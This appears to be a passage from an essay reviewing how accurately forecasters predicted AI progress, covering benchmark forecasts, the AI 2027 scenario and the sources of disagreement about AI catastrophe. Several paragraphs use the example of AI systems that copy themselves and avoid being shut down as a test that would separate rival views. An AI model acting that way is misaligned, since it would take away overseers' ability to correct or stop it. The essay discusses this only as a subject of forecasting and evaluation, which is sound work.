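| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Anna would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time. The comparison is a little unfair because all four answers were yes, so anyone inclined to say yes would score well.

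It is also unclear how many mistakes the forecasters made. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they were so closely linked that the least likely one could happen only along with the rest, the chance of all four would be 2.3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some forecasting experts regard the misses since 2022 as one large correlated error, which even good forecasters make occasionally, and see no need for a new method.

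The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Hanson suspected in 2005 that people overestimate technical change, which was true of the hydrogen forecasts but not of the AI ones. A forecaster who had learned from AI to expect faster progress everywhere would have done even worse on hydrogen.

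Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat extending the trend.

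Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no relationship to their estimates of extinction risk, and the views of the most and least accurate quarters did not differ noticeably. The tournament therefore gives little help in choosing between the experts' 3% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging AI, so the questions due to resolve in 2030, which include more about AI's effects, may be more useful.

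### Predictions for 2025

A later survey asked 421 people, mostly readers of the AI website AI Digest, to predict AI progress during 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their 2025 forecasts with the results. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

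| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
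| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that perfect calibration requires. But the ranges concern only seven outcomes, so many can miss together, as more than 40% of people's did on revenue. They therefore provide much less evidence of calibration than 906 independent forecasts would.

The forecasters underestimated the pace of change in cybersecurity and revenue, but overestimated it in software and public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think the transition is decades away, because she thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters. Better benchmark forecasts would not show that she was wrong about the transition.

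### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a monthly survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In it, 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer the same forecasting questions as superforecasters and members of the public.

In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the results came out, almost five years earlier than forecast.

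A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them, with no model solving more than one. The forecast of 14% was clearly too low, but it was only about three problems below GPT-5.2's 33%. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

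In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80%-success time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

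The experts probably chose the wrong trend to extrapolate. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months, which is roughly METR's long-run rate, but recent progress had been faster. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted six hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. In October he thought this was on track. He says many of his earlier forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last and chose a number halfway between the two trends.

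A good record did not prevent this kind of mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421 forecasters, predicted a 24-hour horizon at 50% success for the end of 2026. Within weeks, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

AI researchers missed by much more on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, in which the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, but by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

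By spring 2026 the panel's long-term views had changed only slightly. On a ten-point scale of how important a technology is, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose by 0.20 points in nine months, and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts.

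### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario includes enough numbers for people to test it, and the group graded the first batch of predictions itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

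The scoring compared how fast each quantity moved with the pace the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading AI company would reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on software tests rose more slowly than predicted. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

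The overall estimate is that progress has been roughly 65% of the predicted pace. This averages the 15 predictions by category, so that the seven about computing power don't dominate. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%. In October 2026 Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%.

In the scenario, AI research takes off in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and their dates after allowing for this range from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

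This calculation assumes that the rest of the scenario depends on the graded quantities. It depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and that speedup was behind schedule. The scenario had predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. At the time of the assessment, METR had found in a randomised trial that AI tools from early 2025 made open-source developers slower. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is much closer to the scenario, but that finding concerns overall progress on easily measured tasks at one company.

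The scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. Naam calculates that its estimate of the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google was more than 100 times too high. But its forecast for the largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 was $38 billion, while Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its own dates in both directions. They moved later during 2025, but the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again.

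Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people post and update predictions, moved in the opposite direction. Their median date for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass several specified tests, went from 2027 to 2028. They may have expected faster progress than occurred, but a median can also move later without anyone having made a mistake. If someone gives an event the same chance of happening every year, her median date is always the same number of years away, so it moves a year later for each year the event doesn't happen.

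### Which methods have worked

Extending a trend has been the best way to forecast benchmarks, as long as the forecaster chose the right trend. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend beat most individuals across all subjects, and the panel's 2026 forecast of task length would have been higher if it had followed the recent trend. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may work worse for AI than starting from a big idea such as scaling laws, although starting from a big idea usually fails in other fields.

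On the economy, by contrast, Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. But someone who predicts every year that AI won't transform the economy will be right until the year it does, so a long run of correct predictions is very little evidence about when that will happen.

Detailed causal models are harder to judge because people have scored so few. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argues that they can work without a precedent, just as someone who sees a car coming can tell whether it will hit her without looking up how often cars hit people. He also gives examples from nuclear physics. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. In 1954 they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and a test bomb exploded with 2.5 times the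 expected force. *AI 2027* has so far matched the speed of progress more closely than most forecasts, but its central claim, that AI research by AI will lead to superintelligence within about a year, remains untested.

### Questions that divide the rival views

Forecasters could learn more from early results by choosing better questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between questions that resolve soon and questions that matter for the long-term risk. They recommend groups of early indicators that are each closely related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to one another, so that each adds new information.

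A question is informative to one person if either answer is reasonably likely and the answer would change her mind. To bring two people closer together, it must usually also be one on which they expect different answers. Suppose that a test in 2030 will show whether AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. A worried forecaster gives this an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 20%. These are their probabilities of an eventual catastrophe, with invented numbers:

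| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If the systems can do it | 24% | 4% | 20 points |
| If they cannot | 4% | 0.25% | 3.75 points |

If we consider the two results equally likely, the average gap after the test is about 12 points, so the test should remove more than a third of the disagreement. The gap shrinks only because the two people expected different results. If both had given the dangerous result a 50% chance, they would have started at 14% and about 2%, and the test would not have narrowed that 12-point gap on average.

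*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a search for such questions in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, and had them work together for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several worried participants said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

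One of their best questions, much like the one in the example, was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between the two sides, typically 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. Common topics of argument, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, explained even less of the disagreement.

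Part of the reason is that the groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also started from different precedents. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

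Karger and colleagues propose another way to get quick feedback on long-term questions. Two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, and the organisers can score them within days. This rewards careful thought if the teams cannot coordinate and each expects the other to try to answer accurately. But it measures how well forecasters predict one another's opinions, so it would not reveal an error that all the best forecasters share. For example, superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and they would still have scored very well if they had predicted one another's answers perfectly.

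The Forecasting Research Institute is also investigating how well AI systems predict the effects of a decision. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute uses Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play it many times, then compare a forecaster's probabilities with how often each outcome occurs. They still have to find out whether skill in the game carries over to the real world, where they can observe only one history.
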